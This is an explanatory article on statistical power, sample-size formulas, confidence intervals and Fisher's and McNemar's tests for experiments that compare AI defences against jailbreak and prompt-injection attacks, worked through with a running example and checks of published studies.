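# Statistical power and sample size in experiments that compare defences against adversarial attacks

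## What a comparison of defences measures, and what statistical power is

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an input designed to make the system misbehave, such as a request worded to get round a chatbot's refusals or an instruction hidden in a web page for an AI agent to read. A defence is any change to a model or system meant to make such attacks fail. Examples are adversarial training (further training on examples of attacks), filters on inputs or outputs, and protective prompts. Researchers compare two defences by running attacks against both and counting how often the attacks succeed.

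Chance affects the count at several points, so the weaker defence can come out ahead by luck, and a real advantage can go undetected. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a stated size if it exists. Researchers can estimate power before running any attacks to learn whether the experiment they have the resources to run is likely to answer their question.

### A running example

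Suppose a team has one chat model and two recipes for adversarial training, defence A and defence B. The team trains the model once with each recipe and saves a copy of each trained model, called a checkpoint. It then tests each checkpoint on its own random sample of 100 test cases from the same large pool. A test case is one fixed task or request paired with an attack. A judge, which can be a model, a rule or a person, decides whether each attack succeeded, and the team records a verdict of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases whose verdict is 1. If 40 of the 100 attacks succeed against defence A and 30 of the 100 succeed against defence B, the ASRs are 40% and 30%.

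A run is one pass of a system through its whole set of test cases, and an arm is all the runs with one defence. The team has a single run in each arm. Every run has a seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, the attack's search, the model's sampling of words or the test software. Changing only the seed can change the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that when nine fixed models were each tested on mathematics problems with 20 seeds, their scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. One of the test sets had only 30 problems, so a single answer changed the score by about 3 points.

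### Standard error and confidence interval

The team wants to know the probability that an attack succeeds across a whole population of attack goals, and the 40% ASR is an estimate of it from 100 verdicts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ASR from this probability in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

The standard error is the typical distance, over repeated samples, between an estimate and the true value. When each verdict is 0 or 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. For defence A this is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and for defence B it is 4.6 points. The team needs the standard error of the difference between the two rates. For independent samples, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, √(4.9² + 4.6²), or about 6.7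 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Here that is 10 ± 13.1, or −3.1 to 23.1 points, so the data are compatible with B being much better or slightly worse than the other defence. If the team repeated the experiment many times and built an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The share that does is called the interval's coverage, and it can fall below 95% when the method's assumptions fail.

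### The two errors, and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which in the example is that A and B would let through the same share of all the attacks in the pool. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one the team observed. The observed difference of ten points is 1.49 standard errors, which under a normal curve gives a p-value of about 0.14, counting differences in either direction. The team calls a difference significant only if the p-value is below a significance level chosen beforehand, usually 0.05, so the ten-point difference is not significant.

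The team can make two kinds of error. It makes a Type I error, or false alarm, if A and B are equally good but the test comes out significant. The significance level is the rate of false alarms that the team accepts. In an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two algorithms over five seeds each and obtained a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms performed the same. The accepted rate applies to each test separately, so false alarms accumulate as a team runs more tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models on 250 prompts each, which makes 21 pairs, without correcting for the number of tests. If all seven models had been equally vulnerable, about one pair would still have come out significant on average (21 × 0.05),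 whereas the paper found 14.

The other mistake is a Type II error, or missed effect, in which B is better but the test result is not significant. Power is one minus the probability of this error.

The power in the example is low. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 30%. Over many repetitions, the observed difference would vary around 10 points with a standard error of 6.7 points, and the test would be significant only when the observed difference exceeded 1.96 × 6.7, or 13.1 points. That would happen in about 32% of repetitions. With 100 cases per arm, the team would miss a real ten-point advantage about two times in three, so its p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence that the defences are equal.

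The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with the chosen power, here 0.8. With 100 cases per arm and an ASR of 40% under defence A, it is about 18 percentage points, so defence B would have to lower the ASR to about 22% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Real experiments have the same limits. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which compares defences for AI agents that keep a memory between sessions, used 40 trials per condition and acknowledges that this design cannot reliably detect small or moderate effects. It reports a power of 0.84 for distinguishing an ASR of 0% from 20%, but only 0.21 for distinguishing 0% from 10%. Changes in the rate of rare failures are even harder to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the power of public test sets to detect a fall in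 the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 22.6% with AdvBench (520 prompts) and 18.7% with HarmBench (400 prompts). Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts per arm in a two-sided test.

### Why small differences cost so much

Power depends on the size of the true difference relative to the standard error of the observed difference. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 standard errors in total, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

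In the example it is 1.49, so the standard error has to shrink by a factor of 1.88. A standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so the team needs 1.88² times as many, or about 350 per arm instead of 100. To detect a difference of five points instead of ten, the team must halve the standard error again, which takes four times as many cases, or about 1,400 per arm. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 35,000 per arm. The required sample thus grows with the inverse square of the difference, as long as the spread of the verdicts stays roughly the same. The sample-size formula that Miller derives therefore has the squared difference in the denominator.

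The spread depends on the two success rates, because verdicts vary most when an attack succeeds about half the time. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* reports that detecting a ten-point difference takes roughly 80 trials per arm when the rates are 0% and 10%, and roughly 450 when they are 50% and 60%. These figures are for an exact test, which suits small counts.

### Where 0.8 comes from

The target of 0.8 goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen. In a 1962 review of one year of a psychology journal, he found that the studies had on average a 48% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, calls 0.8 "a convention proposed for general use". He reasons that much lower power leaves too great a risk of missing an effect, and that much higher power is likely to require a larger sample than the investigator has the resources for. With a significance level of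 0.05, power of 0.8 allows a 20% risk of a miss and a 5% risk of a false alarm, which amounts to treating a false alarm as four times as serious as a miss.

In 1965, Cohen described the factor of four as a rough guess, accepted that others might prefer three or five, and wished that researchers would set the value case by case (quoted in Arslan and Zenker, 2024, *Cohen's Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of testing introduced the two errors, had left the balance between them to the investigator in 1933. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, finds no solid justification for the 80% default and expects that researchers who weighed the consequences would more often aim for 90% or 95%.

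The ratio can also treat the wrong error as the more serious one. Arslan and Zenker give the example of a test for a dangerous contagious infection, where a false positive may put a healthy person in quarantine for some days, but a false negative can lead an infected person to infect others. They also object that the convention suits a single researcher but serves a whole field badly, because at a power of 0.8, one in five faithful replications of a study of a true effect will fail to detect it.

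When comparing defences, either error could be the more serious. After a false alarm, a company may pay for a defence that protects no better than the old one. After a miss, it may keep the weaker defence and, in every hundred attacks, let through ten that the better one would have stopped. If the team in the example thinks a miss deserves more weight than Cohen gave it, it can raise the power with a moderate increase in sample size. Power of 0.9 takes about 470 cases per arm, and power of 0.95, which makes the two error rates equal, takes about 585.

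### Three claims and their populations

All these figures answer the question of how many cases to test. Whether cases are the right thing to count depends on what the team wants to claim. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss two attack methods with ASRs of 0.65 and 0.40. That the first succeeded more often in the experiment is a description, and nobody can dispute it. That it is the more effective method is an inference to a wider population, of the kind that doctors make when they apply the result of a clinical trial to patients outside it. (To call it "superior" adds a value judgement, which no sample size can settle. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero and is of no use to anyone.)

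The narrowest claim about defences covers only the cases and the two checkpoints tested. For example, a team might only want to know which checkpoint stops more attacks from a fixed list of 100 known attacks. If the systems and the judge behave identically every time, running each checkpoint once on the full list is enough. The team has then measured the entire population, which Lakens lists as one justification for a sample size, so there is no sampling error. If the model samples its answers at random, the population is instead all the runs that the two checkpoints could make on the list, so the team has to repeat runs.

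Most evaluators want to draw conclusions about new cases. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen "super-population" of questions, and the standard errors above depend on that assumption. To draw such conclusions, the team must sample test cases, and a larger sample helps. The conclusions apply only to the pool from which the cases come. Kaur points out that a defence may fail mainly on inputs that are rare in the test set but common in use, so a good test result places no limit on the failure rate after release unless the evaluator can argue that the test inputs resemble those in use. In her measurements, the prompts within AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison does not show how similar the test sets are to real attacks.

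The third claim is that recipe B, as a training method, yields more robust models than recipe A. Its population is the set of checkpoints that each recipe could produce under different seeds. Colas and colleagues accordingly model an algorithm's performance as a random variable, and each training run gives one value of that variable. The team in the example has only one value per recipe, so it cannot tell a better recipe from a lucky checkpoint. Extra test cases would only measure the same two checkpoints more precisely, so the team has to train again, several times with each recipe.

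An interval of −3.1 to 23.1 points therefore means little until the reader knows which of these populations it refers to. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, states that its intervals cover the choice of questions and that the effect of rewording the prompts is outside its scope. The team could likewise state that its interval holds for new cases from this pool, with these two checkpoints.

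## Sample size when each defence is tested on separate cases

With 100 cases per arm, the team in the example had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. A short formula gives the number of cases that would raise this chance to 80%. It applies when the two arms have separate, independently drawn cases and each case yields one verdict. (A team that gives both defences the same cases can usually manage with fewer, and needs a different formula.)

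### Deriving the formula

Let p1 and p2 be the true ASRs under defences A and B, and n the number of cases in each arm. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the observed difference follows roughly a normal curve with its centre at p1 − p2. The standard error (SE) of the difference, which combines those of the two arms as before, is

SE = √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

Now picture two such curves on one axis. The null curve has its centre at zero and represents the differences that chance would produce if the defences were equally good. The alternative curve has its centre at p1 − p2. Where the curves overlap, an observed difference could have come from either, so the test needs a cut-off. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level puts cut-offs at 1.96 SE on either side of zero, which leaves 2.5% of the null curve beyond each. Power is the share of the alternative curve beyond the upper cut-off.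 (The share beyond the lower one is about one in a million here.) For 80% of the alternative curve to lie above the cut-off, its centre must be 0.84 SE higher still. The true difference therefore has to span both distances:

p1 − p2 = 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE

Adding cases narrows both curves and leaves their centres where they are. Substituting the expression for SE, squaring both sides and solving for n gives

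n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The first factor is 7.849 when calculated from the two unrounded normal values, and the figures below use this value. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the same formula for any two groups, with the sum of their variances in the square brackets. For a verdict of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p).

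The derivation gives both curves the same width, although under the null hypothesis both arms would have the same success rate. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore uses the average of p1 and p2 to calculate the width of the null curve. For 40% against 30%, this gives 356 cases instead of 354, a much smaller difference than a wrong guess at the two rates would cause.

### Why halving a rare rate is so costly

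For 40% against 30%, the square brackets contain 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is 7.849 × 45, or 354 after rounding up. The same steps give the other rows.

| True ASRs | Sum of variances | Squared difference | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 30% | 0.45 | 0.01 | 354 |
| 20% and 10% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 197 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.1375 | 0.0025 | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.0295 | 0.0001 | 2,316 |
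| 1% and 0.5% | 0.014875 | 0.000025 | about 4,670 |

A ten-point difference takes fewer cases to detect at an ASR of 20% than at 40%, where verdicts vary more. From the second row down, defence B halves the ASR, and the number of cases needed rises steeply as the ASR falls. Between 20% and 1%, the sum of the variances shrinks by a factor of about 17, which reduces the number of cases needed, but the squared difference shrinks by a factor of 400, which increases it by much more.

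Setting p2 to half of p1 in the formula reduces it to n = 7.849 × (6/p1 − 5). For rare successes this is close to 47/p1, so the required sample is inversely proportional to the rate. The 47 is roughly the number of attacks that succeed at the starting rate. In 4,670 cases at an ASR of 1%, about 47 attacks succeed, and at 0.5% about 23 do. The standard error of the difference between these counts is roughly the square root of their sum, √70 or 8.4, and the difference of 23 is 2.8 times that. To show that a defence halves a rare rate, a team therefore needs about 70 successful attacks in total, and almost all the cases it runs will be failures. At a starting ASR of 0.1%, it needs about 47,000 cases per arm.

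Using stronger attacks can reduce the number of cases needed. If attacks succeed against defence A 40% of the time, detecting a halving takes only 79 cases per arm, though the result may not carry over to weaker attacks. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, also needs fewer cases. Kaur puts the one-sided requirement for 1% against 0.5% at 3,679 prompts per arm, about a fifth fewer than for a two-sided test. However, the team then can't report that the new defence is significantly worse, which a buyer would want to know.

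All these figures assume independent cases, but collections of attacks often violate this assumption because they contain many prompts written from a few templates. If one prompt from a template gets through, the others probably will too. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a template. In Kaur's examples, with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. The 354 cases in the first row would become 673 and 1,204. Writing more templates is usually a better use of effort than writing more prompts from each one.

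### The smallest difference that a fixed number of cases can detect

Often the number of cases is settled before anyone thinks about power, because the team is using an existing test set. It can then solve the same equation for the difference:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

The right-hand side contains p2, which depends on the answer, so in general the team tries a value, calculates, and repeats until the two sides agree. Near an ASR of 50% it can skip the repetition, because the sum of the variances is close to 0.5. The result is then 2.80 × √0.005, or about 20 percentage points, with 100 cases per arm, and about 10 points with 400. Since the sum can never exceed 0.5, 2/√n is a quick upper limit on the result at any ASR.

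At low ASRs, the detectable difference is smaller in percentage points, but there is also less room for improvement. With 100 cases per arm and an ASR of 10% under defence A, the difference is detectable only if defence B lowers the ASR to about 1%. If the ASR under defence A is 5%, 100 cases per arm are too few even if defence B is perfect, because the formula gives 150 cases per arm for detecting a fall from 5% to zero.

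These calculations can be used to check published figures, such as the table of minimum detectable effects in *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information. The table gives 11.7 points for 117 cases and 17.2 points for 50, and the paper attributes these figures to a test of two proportions. The table also lists each effect as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two rates after a transformation that evens out their variances. The values of h equal 2.80/√n, which is the formula for comparing one sample with a fixed, known rate. When both rates are estimated from n cases each, the variance of the difference doubles and the detectable h is √2 times larger, so the smallest difference that two arms of 117 cases could detect is roughly 16 or 17 points.

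### Intervals for a single ASR

The formula relies on the normal curve, which describes counts of successes well when there are plenty of both successes and failures. With 100 cases and a true ASR of 1%, the count is 0, 1 or 2 in 92% of samples, so the normal curve fits poorly. The standard error is also unreliable because the team calculates it from the observed rate. If no attack succeeds, √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero and the 95% interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though the data do not prove that the defence never fails.

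Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this affects coverage. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve for averages of many independent observations.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse in smaller samples.

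That 92.5% is an average over all success rates, and the interval is least reliable at the low ASRs of defences that work well. Adding up the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain a given true rate gives the exact coverage at that rate. The results for 100 cases are as follows.

| True ASR | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
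| 40% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

The Wilson interval uses the same normal curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate. It consists of all the rates θ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Its limits are the two roots of the quadratic equation that this condition gives. The interval cannot extend below 0 or above 1, and it keeps a sensible width when every attack fails.

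The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the success rate at which the probability of observing at least as many successes as were seen is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the probability of observing at most that many is 2.5%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, but the interval is wider as a result.

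Suppose 2 of 40 attacks succeed. The normal interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, the Wilson interval from 1.4% to 16.5%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.6% to 16.9%. Reporting the normal interval would understate the plausible upper end of the ASR by about five percentage points.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. They consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for routine use. If a team must guarantee that it is not overstating a defence's safety, Clopper-Pearson may still be better, because the Wilson interval falls slightly short of its stated coverage at an ASR of 1%. Their simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian interval, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. When they drew the rates from other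 distributions, the Bayesian interval tended to be too wide in small samples, although its coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval.

In small samples, the normal interval for the difference between two separately tested models also had coverage far below its nominal level. The Bayesian alternative, which takes a few lines of code, is to draw 2,000 plausible success rates for each model, subtract them in pairs, and keep the middle 95% of the differences. Bowyer and colleagues also mention an interval that Robert Newcombe published in 1998, which combines the Wilson limits of the two arms. For the 40 and 30 successes out of 100 in the running example, Newcombe's method gives −3.2 to 22.7 points, compared with −3.1 to 23.1 from the normal interval. The choice makes no practical difference there because both rates are far from 0% and 100%.

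Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal interval is safe to use, because it depends on the case. They argue for always using the better methods, which take no more effort and do no worse in large samples.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test is the standard replacement when a significance test involves small counts. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how likely each split between the arms would be if the defence made no difference.

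Suppose each defence is tested on 40 separate cases, and 6 attacks succeed against defence A and none against defence B. If the defences are equally good, every set of 6 cases among the 80 is equally likely to be the successes. The probability that all 6 belong to defence A is (40/80) × (39/79) × (38/78) × (37/77) × (36/76) × (35/75), or 0.0128. Adding the equally extreme outcome in which all 6 belong to defence B gives a p-value of 0.026, which is significant at the 0.05 level. With 5 successes against none, the p-value is 0.055, so the difference is not significant.

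Fisher's test guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The actual rate is usually lower, because the p-value can only take a few values. With 6 successes in total, it is 0.026 if they split 6 to 0 and 0.20 if they split 5 to 1. No split gives a value near 0.05, so the test is stricter than the team intended and loses power. In larger samples the possible p-values are closer together and the loss is smaller. For the 40 and 30 successes out of 100, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.18, compared with 0.14 from the normal curve.

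Bowyer and colleagues found that the confidence intervals corresponding to Fisher's test are also conservative. These intervals are for the odds ratio, which is the odds of success in one arm divided by the odds in the other. They always reached their nominal coverage but were too wide, and with 10 cases per model, 17% of them were infinitely wide.

Because of these steps, adding a case can reduce power. Suppose the true ASRs are 0% and 20%. With 24 cases per arm, 5 successes in one arm and none in the other are just significant (p = 0.0497), and the team has a 0.54 probability of seeing at least 5. With 25 cases per arm, the p-value for the same counts is 0.0502, so the team needs 6 successes and its power drops to 0.38. *StatClaim* (2026), which describes a system for checking statistical plans by computer, therefore tests every candidate sample size separately when searching for the smallest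 adequate one. A planner using ordinary software can do the same by calculating power for a range of sizes around the one the software gives.

G*Power, a free program for calculating sample size, covers Fisher's test and the normal test. According to *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*, it also offers unconditional exact tests, which do not hold the total number of successes fixed and usually have more power than Fisher's test.

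### A study that published its own power

*Injection-Execution Dissociation*, the study of agents with memory, planned its comparisons around Fisher's test. Its power figures follow from the example above. With 40 trials per arm and no successes in one arm, the other needs at least 6 successes for a significant result. The binomial probability of reaching 6 is 0.21 if the second arm's true ASR is 10%, and 0.84 if it is 20%. The study also lists the trials per arm needed for 80% power to detect a ten-point difference at several starting rates. The table compares these with the results of the normal formula.

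| True ASRs | Normal formula | Fisher's test, as reported in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | 71 | roughly 80 |
| 5% and 15% | 138 | roughly 160 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | roughly 250 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | roughly 450 |

The last two figures look somewhat high. A common approximation for Fisher's test multiplies the normal result n by ¼ × [1 + √(1 + 4/(n × |p1 − p2|))]². This gives about 157 for 5% and 15%, close to the study's figure, but only about 217 and 405 for the last two rows. A planner who used the study's numbers would test more cases than needed rather than too few.

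Forty trials suited the effects expected in the study, which tested six defences on nine open-weight models. The defence that worked on most of the models removed the tool that the agent uses to read its stored memories. On the seven models whose undefended results could later be reproduced, it reduced successful attacks from 39 or 40 out of 40 to none. Nearly all the other differences were 2.5 percentage points or less. The study gives the power for specific pairs of rates, so a reader can tell that a null result from a single test is evidence against a cut from 20% to zero but little evidence against a cut from 10% to zero.

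Such disclosure is also uncommon in neighbouring fields such as usable security, which studies how people use security tools. *I have the (Developer) Power!*, by Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, examined 74 quantitative papers on usable security from two conferences in 2020 and 2021. Only 8 used a power analysis to plan their sample size.

The memory study's real power is lower than its figures suggest. The power values of 0.21 and 0.84 apply to a single test at the 0.05 level, but the study made 108 comparisons and corrected for them with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/108 and relaxes the threshold slightly after each significant result. Ten comparisons were significant, so the threshold for the next was 0.05/98, or about 0.0005. If one arm had no successes, the other would have needed at least 11 out of 40 for the difference to be significant. With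 a true ASR of 20% in that arm, the probability of this is only 0.16. A power calculation should use the same threshold as the final analysis.

The other problem is that the trials were not independent. Each set of 40 repeated the same attack on the same model at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so the trials were close to copies of one another. The study acknowledges that its intervals describe repeatability and that the effective number of observations is nearer to the number of models than to the 5,040 runs. On one model, Qwen-3-32B, the attack succeeded in 0 of 40 trials in April and in 40 of 40 in June. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²³ for this difference, although the defence and settings appear to have been the same. A later rerun of seven trials matched the April result, and the study did not find the cause. In this section's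 formulas, the sample size is the number of independent cases, and 40 near-copies of one trial provide little more information than a single case.

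## Sample size when both defences face the same cases

Suppose the team in the running example now draws a single sample of 100 test cases and runs both checkpoints on all of them. The ASRs are again 40% and 30%. Each case has two verdicts, so the team can count how often each pair of verdicts occurs.

| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds against A | 27 | 13 | 40 |
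| Attack fails against A | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two verdicts agree on 84 cases. These cases add equally to both ASRs and cancel when the team subtracts them. All the evidence about which defence is better comes from the 16 discordant cases, on which the verdicts differ. In 13 of them, the attack succeeds against A but fails against B, and in the other 3 it fails against A but succeeds against B. B's ASR is therefore lower by (13 − 3)/100, or ten percentage points.

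To find the standard error, the team scores each case +1 if B fixes it, −1 if B breaks it and 0 if the verdicts agree. The mean score is 0.10. The mean of the squared scores is 0.16, the share of discordant cases, so the variance is 0.16 − 0.10², or 0.15. The standard error is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points, compared with 6.7 points for separate samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 17.6 points and no longer includes zero.

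Pairing helps because attacks vary in strength. Some get past almost any defence and others past almost none, so with separate samples one defence can face more of the strong attacks by chance. Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the discordant cases. If the two defences are equally good, B is as likely to break a discordant case as to fix it, so the split between fixed and broken cases should look like a series of coin tosses. With b fixed cases and c broken ones, the approximate version of the test calculates

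z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and compares it with a normal curve. Here z is 10/√16, or 2.5, and the p-value is 0.012. The unpaired test gave 0.14 for the same two ASRs.

The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. The probability of 3 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is 697/65,536, or 0.0106, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.021. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* that this version cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with five or fewer discordant cases. Even if B fixes all five, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, however many cases the team ran.

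A compromise called the mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which gives 0.013 in the example. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the false alarm rates of the different versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test had an average rate of 2.0%, far below the 5% limit. The approximate test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, the mid-p test 43 and the approximate test 42.

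Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, and accept the approximate test if a false positive rate slightly above 5% does not matter. They advise against the exact test and against the approximate test with a continuity correction, which brings its results closer to those of the exact test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that uses the two tests they advise against, the exact test below 25 discordant cases and the continuity-corrected test above that. The library's p-values therefore tend to be too large, and a team that plans to use it should allow for some extra cases.

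### Deriving the sample size

Let ψ be the true share of discordant cases and δ the true difference in ASR. By the same scoring as before, the variance of a single case's score is ψ − δ². If the defences are equally good, δ is zero and the variance is ψ. The null curve therefore has a standard error of √(ψ/n) and the alternative curve one of √((ψ − δ²)/n). As with separate samples, the true difference has to span 1.96 standard errors of the null curve and 0.84 of the alternative curve:

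δ = 1.96 √(ψ/n) + 0.84 √((ψ − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

*The POWER Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, attributes this approximation to a 1987 paper by Connor and describes it as slightly conservative, meaning that it tends to give a sample size a few cases larger than necessary.

In the example, ψ is 0.16 and δ is 0.10. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.96 × 0.4 and 0.84 × 0.387, which add to 1.11. Squaring this and dividing by 0.01 gives 124 cases after rounding up. With separate samples, the team needed about 356 cases in each arm. Each shared case requires two attack runs, one per defence, so the total falls from 712 runs to 248. With only 100 shared cases, power is about 0.71, compared with 0.32 for two separate samples of 100.

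How much a team saves depends on how closely the verdicts agree. If they were independent, so that success against A gave no hint about success against B, the share of fixed cases would be 0.4 × 0.7 and the share of broken cases 0.6 × 0.3. The discordant share would then be 0.46, and the formula gives 359 cases, so pairing saves no runs. (The team would still have to write only half as many cases.)

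| Cases that B fixes | Cases that B breaks | Discordant share ψ | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 77 |
| 13% | 3% | 0.16 | 124 |
| 17% | 7% | 0.24 | 186 |
| 21% | 11% | 0.32 | 249 |
| 28% | 18% | 0.46 | 359 |

For a fixed difference, the number of cases is almost proportional to ψ. The first and last rows show the usual limits of ψ, which according to *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* are the difference and p1 + p2 − 2p1p2, the value for independent verdicts. ψ can exceed the upper limit only if attacks that are strong against one defence tend to be weak against the other, as might happen if each recipe trained on a different family of attacks. If no attack succeeded against both defences, ψ would be 0.70 and the team would need 548 cases, so pairing would reduce power.

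Some published tables seem to contradict this pattern. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* observes that a smaller share of discordant pairs requires more participants, which is true when the ratio of fixed to broken cases stays the same, because the difference then shrinks along with ψ. If B fixes 6.5% of cases and breaks 1.5%, the ratio is the same as in the example, but the difference is only five percentage points and the team needs 249 cases. The team should expect about 20 discordant cases in both designs.

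Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed to study rare failures, but the number is still large. Detecting a fall in ASR from 1% to 0.5% took about 4,670 cases per arm with separate samples. If B stops every attack that A stops, so that ψ is only 0.005, about 1,570 shared cases are enough.

### Estimating the discordant share

The two ASRs alone do not determine ψ, so the team has to estimate it. If the team plans for ψ = 0.16 and runs 124 cases, but the true value is 0.24, the power is 0.63 instead of 0.8. The power falls to 0.50 if the true value is 0.32, and to 0.37 if it is 0.46. Overestimating ψ wastes runs. A team that assumes independent verdicts when the true value is 0.16 runs 359 cases when 124 would have been enough.

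A pilot in which both defences face the same cases can provide an estimate of ψ, the proportion of discordant cases, but the estimate is rough if the pilot is small. If 5 of 30 pilot cases are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for ψ runs from 7% to 34%. A ten-point difference between the defences is possible only if ψ is at least 10%, and values from 10% to 34% require samples of between 77 and about 260 cases. A cautious team plans for a value of ψ towards the upper end of this range.

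Schepers and colleagues offer a way to correct the sample size during the experiment. The team runs a first batch, counts the discordant cases without looking at which defence they favour, and recalculates the sample size, keeping the first batch in the final analysis. This does not increase the false alarm rate, because under the null hypothesis each discordant case is equally likely to favour either defence, however many of them there are. If the team looks at which defence is ahead before choosing the sample size, the false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

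In their simulations, based on a trial of two surgical treatments for childhood glaucoma, the true discordant share was 0.20 and the difference was 15 points. A planner who knew these values would have needed 72 pairs. With a first batch of 15 pairs, the procedure used 96 pairs on average, because a noisy estimate of ψ often made the second batch larger than necessary. With a first batch of 60, it used 79 on average. Power stayed between 83% and 86%. Power also stayed steady in a second set of simulations that varied the discordant share, but there the true difference rose and fell with the share. These simulations therefore do not cover the case that should worry a planner most, in which more verdicts disagree and the difference stays the same.

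Earlier results can replace a pilot if they include the verdict on every case. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) measured how often pairs of models agreed on the validation set of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, and how often they agreed on its test set. Across 144 models, the two agreement rates correlated above 0.99. They warn that such estimates mislead if the two sets come from different distributions or if developers have tuned a model to the validation set. Estimates from a pilot would mislead in the same way if developers had tuned a defence on the pilot attacks.

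If only the correlation φ between the verdicts is available, SAS gives a formula for converting it to the discordant share ψ. For ASRs of 40% and 30%, the formula is ψ = 0.46 − 0.45φ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a discordant share of about 0.24 and a sample of 183 cases.

### How much power earlier comparisons had

Card and colleagues developed these methods to check whether the standard language benchmarks of 2020 were large enough to support researchers' claims. In one of their examples, two models disagree on 10% of questions and differ in accuracy by two percentage points. In their simulations, McNemar's test had a power of about 0.25 with 500 questions and nearly 0.8 with 2,000. The formula above gives 1,960 questions for a power of 0.8.

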